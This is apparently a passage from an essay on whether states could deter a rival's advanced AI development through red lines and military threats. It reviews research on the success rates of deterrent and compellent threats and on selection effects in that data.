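MIRI would prefer earlier red lines that are easier to monitor, such as limits on making advanced chips or on concentrating them in data centres. A new chip factory is much easier to see than a change in how a laboratory works. But an earlier line would delay some of the benefits of AI. The threat could also be less believable, even if it were clearer, because a leader would have to threaten war over a building that might be years away from producing anything dangerous.

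Inspections could make small steps easier to see. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of attack to help states obtain inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation that it would need inspectors to detect.

### How often deterrent threats have worked

*What Makes Deterrence Work* (Huth and Russett, 1984) examined 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which one state threatened to attack another and a third, the defender, tried to prevent the attack. The defender succeeded in 31 cases (57 per cent). Success was more likely if the defender had close economic and political ties to the threatened state and the local military balance favoured the defender. Nuclear weapons, the overall strategic balance and the defender's firmness in earlier crises made no systematic difference.

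Huth's 1988 article *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* found that deterrence succeeded in 34 of 58 cases (59 per cent). It worked better when the defender could deny the attacker a quick victory and answered both force and concessions in kind. In this study, the defender's past behaviour did matter.

Confrontations between great powers are closer to the American and Chinese case. Huth, Gelpi and Bennett tested deterrence theory on 97 of them from 1816 to 1984 and found considerable support for it. Vesna Danilovic's *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* used another set of cases, from 1895 to 1985, and counted compromise as a third outcome between success and failure. In a 2002 book on major powers, she argued that a state's interests in a region do most to make its threats there credible. By that reasoning, a government's stake in AI should matter more than the size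 of its arsenal. However, a rival would find another government's fear of superintelligence much harder to measure than its trade with a region.

These findings depend heavily on the statistical method. Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, reanalysed Huth's data with a model in which each side anticipates the other's choice. They found that nuclear weapons, alliances, trade and the long-term balance of forces all affected the outcome, contradicting several of the earlier results. The model correctly predicted more than 93 per cent of the outcomes, but they tested it on the same cases they had used to build it.

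In 1990, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only ten of Huth and Russett's original 54 cases as genuine attempts at this kind of deterrence. In many of the others, they saw no good evidence that the supposed attacker had meant to attack, so its restraint could not count as a success. They also questioned which side was defending the existing situation. Sechser (2011) recounts in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* their argument that American threats over Taiwan in the 1950s looked like deterrence to Washington but looked to Beijing like an attempt to force it to accept a divided China.

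Huth and Russett replied that this standard was too strict. Governments conceal their intentions, and a defender facing an open threat must respond without knowing whether it is sincere. They had acknowledged in 1984 that nobody can prove why an attacker held back, but were satisfied that the defender's threat was largely responsible in their cases. Their approach is reasonable for studying how to respond to a threat. Lebow and Stein's objection is harder to answer when the question is how often deterrence works, because counting a bluff as a deterred attack can raise the success rate.

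### Threats that demand a change

Demanding that a rival stop automated research already under way is a form of compellence. Sechser collected 210 compellent threats, in each of which a state demanded a material change and threatened military force. The targets complied fully in 87 cases, or 41 per cent. The table compares his results with other figures. Its rows use different definitions, so only large differences between them mean much.

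| Kind of threat | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrent threats to protect another state, 1900–80 | 54 | 57% |
| All compellent threats, 1918–2001 | 210 | 41% |
| Compellent threats with a show of force | 162 | 50% |
| Compellent threats without one | 48 | 12.5% |
| Compellent threats by a nuclear state against a non-nuclear one | 33 | 18% |
| Compellent threats that invoked nuclear weapons, since 1945 | 10 | About 30% |

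Threats backed by a show of force succeeded more often than those without one, which fits the theory that costly signals make threats more believable. But governments that mobilise their forces may have been more determined from the start. Democracies did no better than other states, and states that outspent their targets on their armed forces did worse than the rest. Few of these cases resemble a dispute between the United States and China, because only 20 of the 242 pairs of states involved one major power threatening another.

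Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann used the same data in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book on nuclear coercion, but counted a threat as successful only if the challenger did not have to use force. By that measure, nuclear-armed states succeeded 20 per cent of the time and other states 32 per cent. After allowing for other influences, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that nuclear weapons do little to help states compel others, partly because a challenger's own survival is rarely at stake. A leader who believed that a rival's superintelligence would end the country's independence would be an exception, provided the rival recognised that belief.

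Most of those threats did not mention nuclear weapons. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) found only ten threats since 1945 that invoked nuclear weapons openly or tacitly, and judged about 30 per cent of them successful. With so few cases, one disputed outcome changes the success rate considerably. For example, Downes and Glaser count the Soviet Union's 1969 demand that China negotiate over the border as a success. Sechser and Fuhrmann list it as a failure because China agreed only after some fighting, though it counts as a success under their looser definition.

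### Why the success rates mislead

A threat that a rival fully believes may never appear in these records, because the rival never challenges it. Suppose 100 governments each face a standing threat, 80 believe it and do nothing, and 20 have doubts and start a crisis. If eight of the 20 then back down, a study of crises will report a success rate of 40 per cent, although the threats prevented an attack in 88 of the 100 cases.

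The missing cases can even reverse a finding. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) argues that rational challengers choose their crises based on how likely they think the defender is to fight. If a defender looks likely to fight, only a challenger that badly wants to change the situation will take it on, and such a challenger is hard to stop. Threats can therefore fail more often in the crises where they are most believable. Fearon had earlier applied this reasoning to Huth and Russett's data in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994).

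It would explain why, oddly, deterrence failed more often in that data when the defender had a formal alliance with the state it was protecting. The invented numbers below show how an alliance could help deter attacks and still look harmful.

| | No alliance | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| States that might attack | 100 | 100 |
| Start a crisis | 40 | 10 |
| Back down during the crisis | 24 | 3 |
| Success rate in crises | 60% | 30% |
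| Never attack | 84 | 93 |

The size of the demand also affects the success rate. A post on Duck of Minerva gives a hypothetical example in which strong states demand 90 per cent of what is in dispute, weak states demand 30 per cent, and half of each group get their way. The success rates are equal, although the strong states gain three times as much.

Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for this kind of bias. They checked whether nuclear states did poorly because they made harder demands, and found that 51 per cent of their demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 per cent for other states. A model that also estimated which states would make threats produced much the same results. These checks rule out the simplest explanation, but the subject of a dispute is a crude measure of how much a target cares about it, and targets that expect to give way may do so before anyone makes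 a threat.

In the published 2026 version of *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser distinguish crises that states could have avoided from threats that take the target by surprise. States that stay in an avoidable crisis tend to be well matched in strength and commitment, so nobody can predict the winner from what was known beforehand, and signals during the crisis decide the outcome. After a surprise, the balance of nuclear forces matters more because the target had not already taken it into account. A Chinese government that had never expected data centres to become military targets might be surprised in this sense. But China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, unlike Japan in 1945, which is Downes and Glaser's example of surprise.

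An American president therefore could not treat 57 or 41 per cent as the chance that China would obey a warning about AI. Before China had begun automated research, the chance might be much higher, because if China believed the warning, no crisis would follow. If China went ahead after a clear warning, it would have shown that it doubted the warning or wanted the AI enough to take the risk, and a further threat might then be less likely to work than average. Even if China never began, the president could not easily tell whether the warning had worked or Chinese laboratories were not ready.
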